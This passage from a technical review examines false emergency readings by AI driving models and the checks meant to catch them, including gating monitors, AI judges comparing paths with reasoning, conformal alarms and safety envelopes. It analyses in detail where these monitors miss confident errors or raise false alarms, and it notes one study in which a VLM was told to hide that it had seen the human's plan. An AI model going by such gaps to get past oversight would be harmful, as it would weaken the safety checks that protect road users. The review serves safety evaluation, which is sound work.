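| With the rules | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| With both | 80.0% | 72.5% | 45.0% |

The full system also beat DiLu's published results by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, which is only three or four runs in 40.

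These gains don't show that GPT-3.5 interpreted traffic any better. The rules remove options, so they can prevent a crash even if the model has completely misread the scene. The scoring also ignores needless braking, so a run in which the car kept slowing down for imaginary hazards would count as a success if there was no collision.

The memory could still help with a false emergency, because a low risk figure for keeping speed would count against braking hard. But the stored situations don't include sideways speed or intentions, so a gentle lane change and a swerve could match the same entry. The simulator also supplied exact positions and speeds, which a real car wouldn't have.

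### Choosing among several descriptions

A model that invents an obstacle in one description may leave it out of the next. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this inconsistency to choose among several descriptions of the same image without knowing what the image really shows.

Software first converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix *M*, which the method splits into *M* = *R* + *E*. *R* contains the main patterns that the rows share, and *E* contains the rest. To find *R*, the method uses singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the matrix they account for. It keeps the fewest directions that together account for at least 95% of the sum of the squared entries.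 Each description's score is the length of its row in *E*, and the method chooses the description with the lowest score.

The real embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose the first number represents a lane change and the second an obstacle. Three descriptions mention only the lane change, and the fourth adds the obstacle.

| Description | Row of *M* | Row of *R* | Score |
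|---|---|---|---|
| The car is changing lanes | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| The car ahead is moving over | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| A car is entering our lane | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| The car is swerving around an obstacle | (1, 0.4) | (1.03, 0.11) | 0.30 |

A single direction accounts for 97% of this matrix, so *R* keeps only that direction. The fourth description fits that direction worst, and the method does not select it.

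If three of the four descriptions mention the imaginary obstacle, those three score 0.09 and the accurate one scores 0.29, so the method rejects the only accurate description. If all four mention the obstacle, every score is zero and the method can't detect a problem. It would also reject the only description that correctly mentioned a ladder.

Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 nuScenes images, which they shrank to make mistakes more likely. Three small VLMs each wrote ten descriptions per image. GPT-4o compared every sentence with the dataset's labels, and people checked the results. The table shows the share of descriptions with no hallucinations. In the debate method, the models read one another's descriptions and revise their own over two rounds.

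| Model | Without selection | Choosing among its own descriptions | Leading a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% | 81% |

Choosing from a mixture of all three models' descriptions worked best, at 87%. It took 0.84 seconds per scene, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 seconds for a debate. But 0.84 seconds is still about half the time available to correct the mistake in the earlier braking example.

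The small gains for single models suggest that their descriptions often shared the same errors. If each of Qwen's descriptions had carried an independent 29% chance of containing a hallucination, faulty descriptions would have outnumbered accurate ones in only about 4% of scenes, and a good selection method should have gained more than 2 points. The scores may also partly reflect differences in wording, which would weaken the method even when the errors are independent.

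Mixing models helps because they make different mistakes, but Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct an object that all the models invent. Shared errors seem quite likely with lane changes, since most of the VLMs in the speed tests had the same trouble using a sequence of images. If one lane change in five misled every model, the selected description would still be wrong one time in five, however many descriptions the system compared.

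Asking for the same fact in a different form can expose some errors that repeating the question would miss. Winter and colleagues asked for vehicle speeds both as a category and in km/h. With a single image, 18.4% of the paired answers clearly contradicted each other, for example by calling a vehicle "stopped" and giving its speed as at least 18 km/h. This check can't detect errors when both answers are wrong but agree.

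The labels in the selection test covered objects, their attributes and their positions. They didn't cover intentions.

### Training a model to question its own plan

In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reviews its plan before acting on it. They trained it to write the plan in timed steps, such as "decelerate" from 0 to 4.5 seconds. The model can then write a short passage about what would go wrong if it followed the plan, revise the steps, and produce a path. It can skip the review for easy scenes.

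The training examples came from the model's own mistakes. The researchers ran an earlier version on recorded drives and selected scenes where its path was poor but improved when they gave it the human driver's plan. A larger VLM then compared the two plans and explained why the human's was better. The researchers instructed it to hide that it had seen the human's plan. They trained the final model on about 200,000 of these examples, along with ordinary driving data.

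The researchers scored each model on the best of its six proposed paths, using that path's average distance from the one the human took. Without route information, this error was 0.84 m for a version that planned without reviewing and 0.77 m for the model that reviewed its plans. The share of paths that collided with another road user's recorded path fell from 2.2% to 1.9%. The model reviewed its plan in about 15% of cases. When the researchers forced it to do so every time, the error rose to 0.93 m, and its revised plans matched the human's less closely than its first drafts.

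Much of the improvement came from extra training on difficult scenes. A model trained on the same scenes without the explanations achieved about two thirds of the gain, with an error of 0.79 m for the best of its six paths. Its average error over all six paths was 1.50 m, slightly lower than the reviewing model's 1.56 m.

One of the paper's examples resembles the motorway scenario. The self-driving car was following another car on a clear highway while a third car overtook in the next lane. The first plan was to slow down for 4.5 seconds. The review rated this as too cautious and shortened the slowdown to 0.3 seconds, which suited the traffic better.

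In another example, the review made the plan worse. A car had cut in at an intersection, and the model's first plan was a sensible one, to wait about 3 seconds and then pull away. The review wrongly treated moving off as running a red light, so the revised plan kept the car still for the full 6.4 seconds. The human driver set off after about 4.5 seconds. The model had misidentified the main reason to wait, which was the other car rather than the light.

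The review uses the same images and network as the first plan, so if the model has misread a lane change as a swerve around an obstacle, it may well predict that keeping its speed would end in a collision with that obstacle. The researchers measured whether revisions brought paths closer to the human's, but not how often the reasons were true. The larger VLM had also fitted its explanations to an answer it already had, so some of the reasons the model learned from it may have been invented too.

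### Rewarding reasoning that matches the action

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the first of the two Alpamayo models that Nguyen and colleagues later tested. The model first learned to imitate written explanations of driving decisions from a dataset of about 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

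The score had three parts. For the first, another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text. For the second, a program converted the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and gave 1 point if these matched the behaviour stated in the reasoning and 0 otherwise. The third part favoured paths close to the human driver's and penalised collisions and jerky movement.

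NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Reasoning matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but made it match the planned path less closely. The reward for matching fixed this, but it only compares what the model says the self-driving car will do with the path it plans. It does not check what the other car is doing. If the model writes that another car is swerving around an obstacle and that the self-driving car must brake hard, and then plans to brake hard, it gets the full point even if there is no obstacle. The model gets nothing if it correctly describes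 a lane change and says it will ease off, but then plans to keep its speed.

Grading the reasoning could catch the imaginary obstacle if the reference text is accurate. The grading model receives only the most recent camera images, so it can't independently judge how abruptly the other car moved. It also gives 3 out of 5 for roughly correct behaviour with slightly incorrect reasoning, so a model that reported the imaginary obstacle but slowed gently might still score 3.

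NVIDIA used "vehicle cut-in" as one of the scenarios for selecting recordings, so the model does see other cars' lane changes in training. The people who wrote explanations for the reference texts could cite as causes only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision, which discourages them from inventing reasons in hindsight. But NVIDIA had people check only about a tenth of the data and relied on models such as GPT-5 for the rest. The reference texts also explain the self-driving car's decisions, so they don't have to say why another driver changed lanes.

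The comparison of the two Alpamayo models suggested that closer agreement between reasoning and action can make a false reading more harmful. If the matching rates in the table also apply to false emergencies, then out of 100 texts that wrongly called for braking, 62 would come with a matching path after imitation alone, and 85 after training with the rewards for reasoning and matching. After the reward training, the model would have to produce about 27% fewer false emergencies to keep the number of needless brakings the same.

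## Can the car check a reading before acting on it?

Training may make false emergencies rarer, but it is unlikely to eliminate them, so the car also needs a way to catch them before it brakes too hard. In the motorway example, it has about 1.7 seconds to do so. Confident mistakes are the hardest to catch. If the model wrongly assigns a 95% probability to the merging car swerving around an obstacle, a check that flags only low-confidence readings will miss the mistake.

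Researchers have tried comparing the model's reading with measured movement or with the planned path, and looking for signs of uncertainty inside the model. Other researchers judge the path without using the reading. None of these studies tested the imaginary swerve, but one ran a small test on merging vehicles.

### Blocking a manoeuvre when the reading and the geometry disagree

In *Gating Before Commitment*, Xu and Sankar (2026) added a small language model that can stop a planned manoeuvre before the car carries it out. The model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with about 0.5 billion parameters. Ten times a second, it receives a text record of nearby vehicles' positions, closing speeds, headings and lanes. It labels the main interaction as yield, block, merge, pass or uncertain.

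Separate software describes the geometry, such as a gap opening or a vehicle crossing a lane line, including the car's own planned movement. A fixed table then gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much the label and the geometry disagree. For example, "pass" with a lane crossing scores 0.8.

The system calculates a score *s* for each cycle and smooths it into a running score *S*:

*s* = (1 − *c*) + *λd*

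*S* = *α* × (previous *S*) + (1 − *α*) × *s*

Here *c* is the model's confidence in its label and *d* is the disagreement. Xu and Sankar set *λ* to 1 and *α* to 0.7, and at first used a threshold of 0.55 for *S*. When *S* reaches the threshold, the gate blocks the planned sideways movement and steers the path back towards the lane centre. This takes about 38 milliseconds per cycle, not counting perception.

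### How routine passes became conflicts

In the first version, "uncertain" had a disagreement of 0.5 with any clear geometric forecast. Suppose the model chooses "uncertain" with a confidence of 0.6. Then *s* is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the running score *S* in each cycle is 70% of its previous value plus 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The table shows the result when *S* starts at zero and nothing changes on the road.

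| Cycle | *S* if "uncertain" counts as 0.5 disagreement | *S* if it counts as none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.35 |

The score crosses 0.55 on the third cycle, although the model has only classified the interaction as uncertain. All nine false triggers (interventions when nothing was wrong) in 5.9 minutes of quiet city driving happened this way. A vehicle passed normally, the model classified the interaction as uncertain, and the score built up.

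This scoring looks even stranger given how Xu and Sankar produced the training labels. A program labelled 55,433 short stretches of nuScenes driving according to what each vehicle did over the next two seconds. It used "merge", for example, for a vehicle that entered the ego vehicle's lane while closing sideways, and "uncertain" for anything that fitted none of its four rules. About 55% of the examples were labelled "uncertain", so the label often means that nothing on the list is happening, which gives little reason to suspect danger.

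### Treating uncertainty as abstention

In the redesigned version, "uncertain" adds no disagreement and can raise an advisory but not an intervention. Xu and Sankar also lowered the threshold to 0.35 and kept the alarm on until the score fell below 0.25. On the same quiet driving, false triggers fell from nine to two, or from 1.54 to 0.341 a minute. That is still about 20 an hour, and with only two events, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.04 and 1.2 a minute.

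The redesign only partly stopped low confidence from counting as conflict. In the last column of the table, the score reaches 0.35 on the sixth cycle, but the gate cannot intervene while the label is "uncertain". If the next label is "pass", with a confidence of 0.6 and no disagreement, the score rises to 0.37 and the gate intervenes. One of the two remaining false triggers was similar, with a "pass" label at 0.53 confidence and an unremarkable forecast.

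The gate did much worse on unfamiliar video. In eight minutes of highway driving from another dataset, the redesigned version triggered 60 times, or 7.5 times a minute, and the first version triggered 203 times. The lane detector relied on a yellow centre line, which this footage lacked, and it found the lane in only 4.5% of frames. The redesigned version triggered 22 times as often per minute on the highway as in the quiet city driving, but only about four times as often per judgement, because the system made ten judgements a second on the highway and two in the city.

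In 44 of the 60 highway triggers, the model had labelled a vehicle as blocking in dense traffic, with a median confidence of 0.84. The training program used "block" for a vehicle that stays ahead at constant speed while the gap does not grow. Ordinary car-following fits that description, so some of these labels may have been correct even though the interventions were unnecessary.

The 0.341 figure also leaves out lane changes into the self-driving car's path, because Xu and Sankar chose quiet scenes with no merging, blocking or yielding. They tested ten merge scenes separately. The first version raised its highest alarm during the merge in six of them, and the redesigned version did so in four. Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing an ordinary lane change setting off an emergency response. But the alarm only shows that the score was high. The model may not have described an emergency,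 and Xu and Sankar don't say how urgent the merges were.

### Would the gate stop a confident false emergency?

The five labels don't include an emergency, so the closest equivalent to a false emergency reading is a wrong label given with high confidence. At 0.95 confidence, a wrong label that fits the geometry scores only 0.05, and the gate doesn't intervene. A wrong label with a disagreement of 0.8 scores 0.85, which pushes the running score past 0.35 on the second cycle. The gate then intervenes, but it can't determine whether the label or the planned manoeuvre was wrong.

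The intervention would help if the self-driving car were about to copy the imaginary swerve, because the gate blocks sideways movements. It would not stop the car from braking hard in its own lane.

### Replaying a Tesla crash

Xu and Sankar designed the gate for a different error, in which the car makes a bad steering correction just after another vehicle has passed. Their main example is video of a Tesla Model 3 that left a road in Toney, Alabama, in early 2025, hit a tree and overturned. The driver told Electrek (*Tesla Full Self-Driving veers off road, flips car in scary crash*, 2025) that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The steering wheel began turning rapidly just after an oncoming car passed, leaving the driver no time to react.

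The cause is disputed. Electrek speculated that the system had reacted to shadows on the road. The driver shared Tesla's data report, which members of a message board discussed in the thread *Self driving cars are still decades away*. One member read it as showing that the system switched off about 2.6 seconds before the crash, just after the data showed a leftward force on the steering. Members disagreed about whether the driver or the software had applied that force. Xu and Sankar assume that the crash was a planning failure, but this evidence, though weak, means that it may not have been.

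The researchers had no access to Tesla's software, so they built a simple planner that steered towards the lane centre it estimated from the video. The passing pickup disturbed the lane estimates for a few frames, and the planner drove off the road much as the real car had. The table shows what happened in the replay.

| Time after the pickup passed | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 ms | A separate check finds that the planned path leaves the road corridor, but does not change it |
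| 167 ms | The car starts to drift |
| 234 ms | The redesigned gate blocks the manoeuvre and corrects the path |
| 400 ms | Without the gate, the car leaves the corridor |

The model labelled the interaction "pass" with a confidence of only 0.51, while the car's own plan crossed the lane. The score for that cycle was 0.49 + 0.8 = 1.29. Smoothing reduced it to 0.39, which was still enough to exceed the redesigned threshold in a single cycle. The gate kept the car in the corridor in all ten replays, but the decisions were identical each time, so the replays amount to one success.

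The other four failures came from a public collection of crash videos. The redesigned gate raised the alarm before the car began to drift in three of them, and 1.1 seconds too late in the fourth. It never kept the car in the corridor, because the car was already at the edge when the alarm came. So the evidence that the gate can rescue a bad plan comes from a single crash, replayed with a substitute planner.

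Xu and Sankar concluded that the first version had caught the failure with the late alarm only by coincidence. Its alarm came 100 milliseconds before the drift began, but the model had answered "uncertain" in 10 of the preceding 12 cycles, and they attributed the alarm to the scoring fault.

### Does the language model improve on a geometric rule?

To find out what the language model contributed, Xu and Sankar compared the gate's score with a rule that uses only geometry. The rule gives a 1 when the forecast shows a lane crossing and a 0 otherwise. They smoothed both scores the same way and tested them on recorded movements of other vehicles, 394 with a merge or a block and 1,863 without.

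With thresholds set so that each method wrongly flagged 9.3% of the vehicles without a conflict (about 173 false alarms each), the geometric rule caught 80.0% of the conflicts (about 315) and the model's score caught 23.4% (about 92). Among conflicts flagged in advance, the rule's median warning time was also a second longer.

The test somewhat favours the rule, because both the rule and the program that defined a conflict use sideways movement. But the language model also had an advantage, because it had learned from the same program's labels. In a separate accuracy test, the model recognised only 23% of merges, the label that matters most here.

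These figures don't measure how well either method separates emergencies from ordinary driving. The program counted every merge as a conflict, even gentle ones, so the motorway lane change would count as one despite its time to collision of 17.5 seconds. A geometric rule that flags every lane crossing would flag it too. To classify it as harmless, the system would also have to use the gap and the closing speed.

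The language model did better on the five replayed failures. When both methods were barred from intervening during "uncertain" cycles, the full score raised the alarm sooner than the geometric rule in four of the five. Without the ban, the rule produced four false triggers on the quiet driving, and the model's "uncertain" labels would have suppressed all four. So the model may be most useful for holding back interventions. Xu and Sankar caution that "uncertain" is the model's most common label, so it may be holding them back indiscriminately.

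The researchers rebuilt the system in August 2026 after losing the original. They tested the redesign on the same data that had exposed the first version's fault, so the results need repeating on new recordings.

### Comparing the path with the text

For a VLA that writes out its reasoning, another option is to check that the planned path matches the text. *Drive the Thoughts* tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, using a second AI model as the judge. The best version also gave the judge the path's position relative to the lane, so that following a bend would not look like a lane change. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this version caught 21 of 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of 74 matching pairs.

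Speed is a problem for this check. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds, more than twice the 1.7 seconds available in the braking example. A model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text took about 0.1 seconds but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of a third judge's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

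Like NVIDIA's training reward for matching text and path, the check would miss a confident but false report of an emergency whenever the car acted on it. If the car sensibly ignored the false text and kept a steady speed, the check would flag good driving. The researchers avoided this problem by testing only the 100 texts that people had already judged reliable, and they say a working system would need to screen the text first.

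The check did catch some unsafe paths that had other causes. Of the nine unsafe paths in those 100 cases, seven contradicted their text, and the best version of the check flagged all seven.

### Setting a limit on missed dangers

An alarm is easier to rely on if its error rate has a known limit. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm designed to miss no more than 10% of dangerous paths. The system draws each planned path on the front-camera image and uses a vision-language model to estimate whether following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

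The method, conformal prediction, sets the alarm threshold using past cases with known outcomes. Suppose 19 past paths ended in collisions. The method ranks them by the model's danger rating, from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the 18th rating. If a new dangerous path is like the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The alarm misses it only if it comes 19th or 20th, a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

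This works no matter how poor the model is, although a poor model will raise more false alarms. Marques and colleagues refined the method by training a simple probe on the VLM's internal representations and giving more weight to past scenes that resembled the current one. They tested it on 15,321 frames from the CARLA simulator.

| Model | Dangerous paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
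| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B alone | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data break this condition, because neighbouring frames of a drive are related and the test scenarios differed from the calibration ones. The results of nearly 90% are therefore encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover them. The highway video that confused the gate shows how badly a calibrated threshold can transfer to a real road.

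The alarm is also designed to limit how many dangerous paths the system misses, which is a different error from mistaking a safe situation for an emergency. It flags about half of the safe paths, and since dangerous paths are rare in normal driving, nearly all its alarms would be false. It would probably also fail to flag needless hard braking, because the front camera does not show the car behind.

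Some of those false alarms occurred because the monitor was unsure. For 37.6% of frames, the calibrated Qwen monitor could rule out neither "safe" nor "unsafe", and it raised an alarm anyway. Marques and colleagues suggest that the car could respond differently in such cases. The published figures imply that if the car treated them as abstentions, between 7% and 24% of safe paths would still set off an alarm.

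Nobody appears to have tried it, but a developer could apply the same method to false emergencies directly, by calibrating on ordinary lane changes. The calculation needs at least 999 examples to set a threshold that accepts no more than one in a thousand ordinary lane changes as an emergency, and these would be easy to collect. But if the model assigned at least 99% confidence to an emergency in more than one in a thousand ordinary lane changes, the threshold would have to be above 99%, and the system might then reject many real emergencies.

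### Looking for contradictions inside the model

Calibration works with the model's estimates as given. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for contradictory evidence in the layer just before the model chooses each word. Their method treats each feature in that layer as evidence for or against each possible word and adds up the weight on each side. It then converts a total weight *w* into a degree of belief, 1 − e^(−*w*).

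For a simplified example with one word, suppose the evidence for "swerving" has a weight of 2 and the evidence against it has a weight of 1.5. These weights give degrees of belief of 0.86 and 0.78, and multiplying them gives a conflict score of 0.67. If the weights are 3 and 0.1, the conflict score is only 0.09. The full method compares all possible words and averages the scores over the reply.

A second score, ignorance, measures missing information and rises as the evidence against the possible words weakens. In the example with weights of 3 and 0.1, ignorance would be high, at 0.90. But a correct reading that nothing contradicted would get the same score.

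Huang and colleagues tested four small VLMs on questions about which objects were in a picture and how they were related. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher conflict score 76.1% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. A standard measure based on the model's output probabilities reached 74.2%, so looking inside the model helped only a little. Results ranged from 61.1% for InternVL2.5-8B to 85.5% for MoF-7B.

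The calculation takes less than a millisecond, so it would easily fit in a car's planning cycle. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

The method could catch a false emergency if part of the model's internal evidence pointed to an ordinary lane change. It would be much less useful if the model had learned to associate any car at an angle with swerving, because nothing inside the model would contradict the mistake. None of the questions concerned a driver's intention, so the 76.1% figure may not apply here.

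Huang and colleagues also offered the models "None of the above" as an answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 0.27% of the time and InternVL2.5-8B never did, although both got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. When told to choose it if unsure, they still did so no more than about 5% of the time. A developer who wants a model to abstain will probably have to train it to, as Xu and Sankar did, or measure its uncertainty some other way.

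### Checking the path without the text

*DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that estimates whether a planned path needs correcting and in which direction. The network uses only the path, images from four cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and the route instruction. It doesn't receive the language model's description of the scene, so a convincing but wrong description can't mislead it. It learned to make both estimates from comparisons with human driving, and it takes 80 milliseconds per path.

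He and colleagues added DriveVer to four existing planners and tested them on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real drives. On the first version of the benchmark, overall scores rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points out of 100. Most of the gain came from covering more distance. The score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 0.1 to 0.7 points for all four planners.

A push towards less timid driving could help with false emergencies. Suppose a planned path makes the car brake needlessly. The car hits nothing and keeps a safe time to collision, but it covers half the expected distance and fails the comfort test. The benchmark's formula gives this path (5 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 12, or 62.5 points out of 100. DriveVer's training treated any path scoring below 94.8, the average for human drivers, as needing correction, so DriveVer might well flag this one.

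But the correction would be far too small. DriveVer moves the path by a fixed total amount, which He and colleagues set at 0.5, so no point should shift more than about half a metre. Braking from 30 to 18 m/s over two seconds leaves the car 12 m behind where it would otherwise be. DriveVer would be more useful if its warning made the planner produce a new path, but He and colleagues did not test that. NAVSIM would be a poor place to try it, because the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks and the driver behind never reacts to the braking.

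## Can the rest of the system keep a wrong reading from causing harm?

No check catches every confident mistake, so developers also limit what the model can make the car do. If the model can't order hard braking, a false emergency can cause it only through another part of the system. In some designs the model only advises a separate driving program or chooses a lane, and in others it adjusts the car's safety limits. The results so far come from simulators.

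### Giving hints to a separate driving policy

*HCRMP* (Chen, Leng and colleagues, 2025) leaves the steering, throttle and brakes to a separate neural network, called a policy, trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA. The policy receives camera images, the road layout, the route and the car's own motion. The language model adds two short codes, one for the type of situation and one for the directions of the most important road users. Because the policy learns from the results of its own driving, it can learn to give little weight to codes that don't help.

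The model also influences training. Separate networks score each action for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency, and the model sets the weight of each score using passages retrieved from traffic regulations. Suppose hard braking scores +1 for safety, −1 for comfort and −1 for efficiency. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is −0.2, so training discourages it. Raising the safety weight to 0.6 and lowering the other two to 0.2 changes the total to +0.2, so training encourages it. Even without controlling the brakes, a model that mistook ordinary traffic for an emergency could therefore teach the policy to brake too readily.

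The table shows the share of medium-traffic runs completed without a major violation. AutoReward and VLM-RL are earlier systems that use a language model or VLM to produce training rewards.

| System | Overtaking | Merging | Hidden pedestrian | "Trilemma" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCRMP | 93% | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| AutoReward | 76% | 85% | 31% | 58% |
| VLM-RL | 52% | 53% | 53% | 58% |

In the two dangerous scenarios on the right, averaged over light, medium and heavy traffic, HCRMP still collided in 32% of runs, compared with 44% for VLM-RL. HCRMP also drove faster, so its lower collision rate didn't come from driving slowly.

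The comparisons don't include deliberately false hints, so these results don't show how well the policy resists them. In a separate test of the trilemma scenario, a version with the scene codes succeeded in 54% of runs and a version without them in 40%. The policy evidently relied on the hints, so wrong ones could cause some harm.

Chen and colleagues justify their design with a "non-hallucination rate" of 57.95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025. The figure covers five kinds of task that involve understanding a driving scene and responding to it, but the paper gives little detail about the questions or the scoring. It cites *STI-Bench* (2025), which tests how precisely models judge space and motion, beside the model's name. *STI-Bench* reports an average accuracy of 41.4% for the same model, and 33.1% on speed and acceleration, so the 57.95% is not the benchmark's overall result.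 None of these figures measures how often the model invents a driver's intention, and much stronger models have since appeared.

### Letting the model choose the lane but not the braking

In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 choose the lane on a simulated three-lane highway and left the speed and steering to a conventional controller. The controller plans a short way ahead, trying to travel as far and as smoothly as possible while keeping a minimum distance from everywhere the other cars might be. If it can't find a path in the chosen lane, GPT-4 has to choose again. If no choice works, the car stays in its lane and brakes.

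GPT-4 cannot order an emergency stop in this design. If it mistook the merging car in the motorway example for one swerving around an obstacle, it might choose another lane, but the controller would move there only if there was room. The backup brake also relies on measurements, not on GPT-4's description of the scene. Its deceleration is the difference between the squares of the two cars' speeds, divided by twice the gap (less a margin). In the example, ignoring the margin, this is (30² − 28²) / (2 × 35), or about 1.7 m/s². That is far more than the 0.06 m/s² needed, because the formula treats the other car's position as fixed, but the braking is still moderate.

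The system had no collisions in five runs totalling 1,500 control steps. An earlier language-model driver collided in four of its five runs, and an error in calling the model spoiled the fifth.

In a second experiment, the language model also labelled nearby drivers as cooperative or aggressive while the self-driving car changed lanes. It based the label on each car's time to collision over the previous three steps. Other software checked the time to collision and the order of the steps in the lane change, but nothing checked the label. If the model wrongly labelled a driver cooperative, the self-driving car might begin a lane change that the controller then had to abort. If it wrongly labelled a driver aggressive, the self-driving car would give up a lane change it could have made safely, and the safety checks would not detect the error.

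The full system completed all 17 simulated lane changes without a collision, but a system with a true collision rate as high as about 16% could plausibly do the same. Without the backup brake, 23.1% of runs ended in a collision, so the brake, rather than the model's judgement, provided much of the protection.

### How responsibility-sensitive safety defines a safe gap

A controller that keeps its distance needs a definition of a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a more modest rate until it stops. The minimum safe gap is the one that just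 avoids contact:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, *ρ* is the response time, and *a* is the maximum acceleration of the car behind during that time. The car behind then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the formula gives a negative value, the minimum gap is zero.

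Suppose the ego vehicle in the motorway example has a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The formula gives 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 49, or about 86 m. The merging car is 35 m ahead, so the rule classes an ordinary lane change as dangerous even without a language model. RSS is stricter than time to collision here partly because it assumes that the car ahead might brake hard at any moment, whereas time to collision assumes that neither car brakes.

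The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking.

| Braking of the ego vehicle | Braking of the car ahead | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 86 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 46 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26 m |
| 4 m/s² | Unlimited | 135 m |

The lane change is safe under the assumptions in the third row. The last row treats the car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to decide which numbers to use.

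The full rule demands less of the ego vehicle than the 86 m suggests. The merging car created the danger by moving sideways, so its driver has the first duty to stop moving over. If that driver keeps moving over, the ego vehicle must take evasive action if any is available that would avoid a collision and restore a safe gap within a set time. Slowing at 1 m/s² would restore a safe gap in about six seconds. By then, the ego vehicle would be travelling at 24 m/s, 41 m behind the merging car.

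A simpler system might apply only the formula and immediately brake at 4 m/s². It would reach a safe gap in about 1.7 seconds, after slowing to about 23 m/s. Under the earlier assumptions about the driver behind, the gap to the following car would shrink by about 10 m, compared with 18 m in the hard-braking example.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the lengthwise part of RSS do not collide. The proof assumes, among other things, that the car ahead never brakes harder than *B*.

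### Letting the model adjust the safety limits

A fixed *b* that suits dry asphalt is too optimistic on snow. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to adjust it. The model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting, and a fixed table converts the labels into estimates of grip and visibility. These estimates set a safety envelope, which limits the car's combined braking and steering, its following distance and its drift towards the lane edges. An ordinary controller then drives within the envelope.

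A false emergency about another driver can't enter the system through these labels, since none of them describes a road user.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA with a car ahead that braked hard to a stop from speeds of 40 to 90 km/h. A run succeeded if the self-driving car stopped at a safe distance without leaving its lane. Each controller had 18 runs per condition.

| Controller | Dry road, clear day | Wet road, rain at night | Snow, clear night | All 54 runs |
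|---|---|---|---|---|
| No envelope | 100% | 50% | 6% | 52% |
| VLM-MPC (a VLM tunes the controller) | 100% | 78% | 50% | 76% |
| Envelope fixed for good conditions | 100% | 94% | 50% | 82% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model's labels clearly helped on snow, where the fixed envelope was based on more grip than the road had. But every run involved a real emergency, so the test doesn't show whether the system brakes needlessly.

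A wrong label could still make the ego vehicle too cautious. Suppose it is following the merging car on a dry road and can use all the available grip to brake. With the grip that Yang and colleagues assume for a dry surface, and the other numbers unchanged, the minimum gap is about 27 m. If the model wrongly labels the road as snowy, the minimum gap rises to about 211 m.

After fine-tuning, the model labelled the surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, up from 84.5%. The system takes a new reading every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, so an error rate of 0.57% would mean about ten wrong surface readings an hour. The errors would probably come in clusters. The rate could be higher on a real road because the test images came from the same simulator as the training images.

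### Needless braking can pass every safety check

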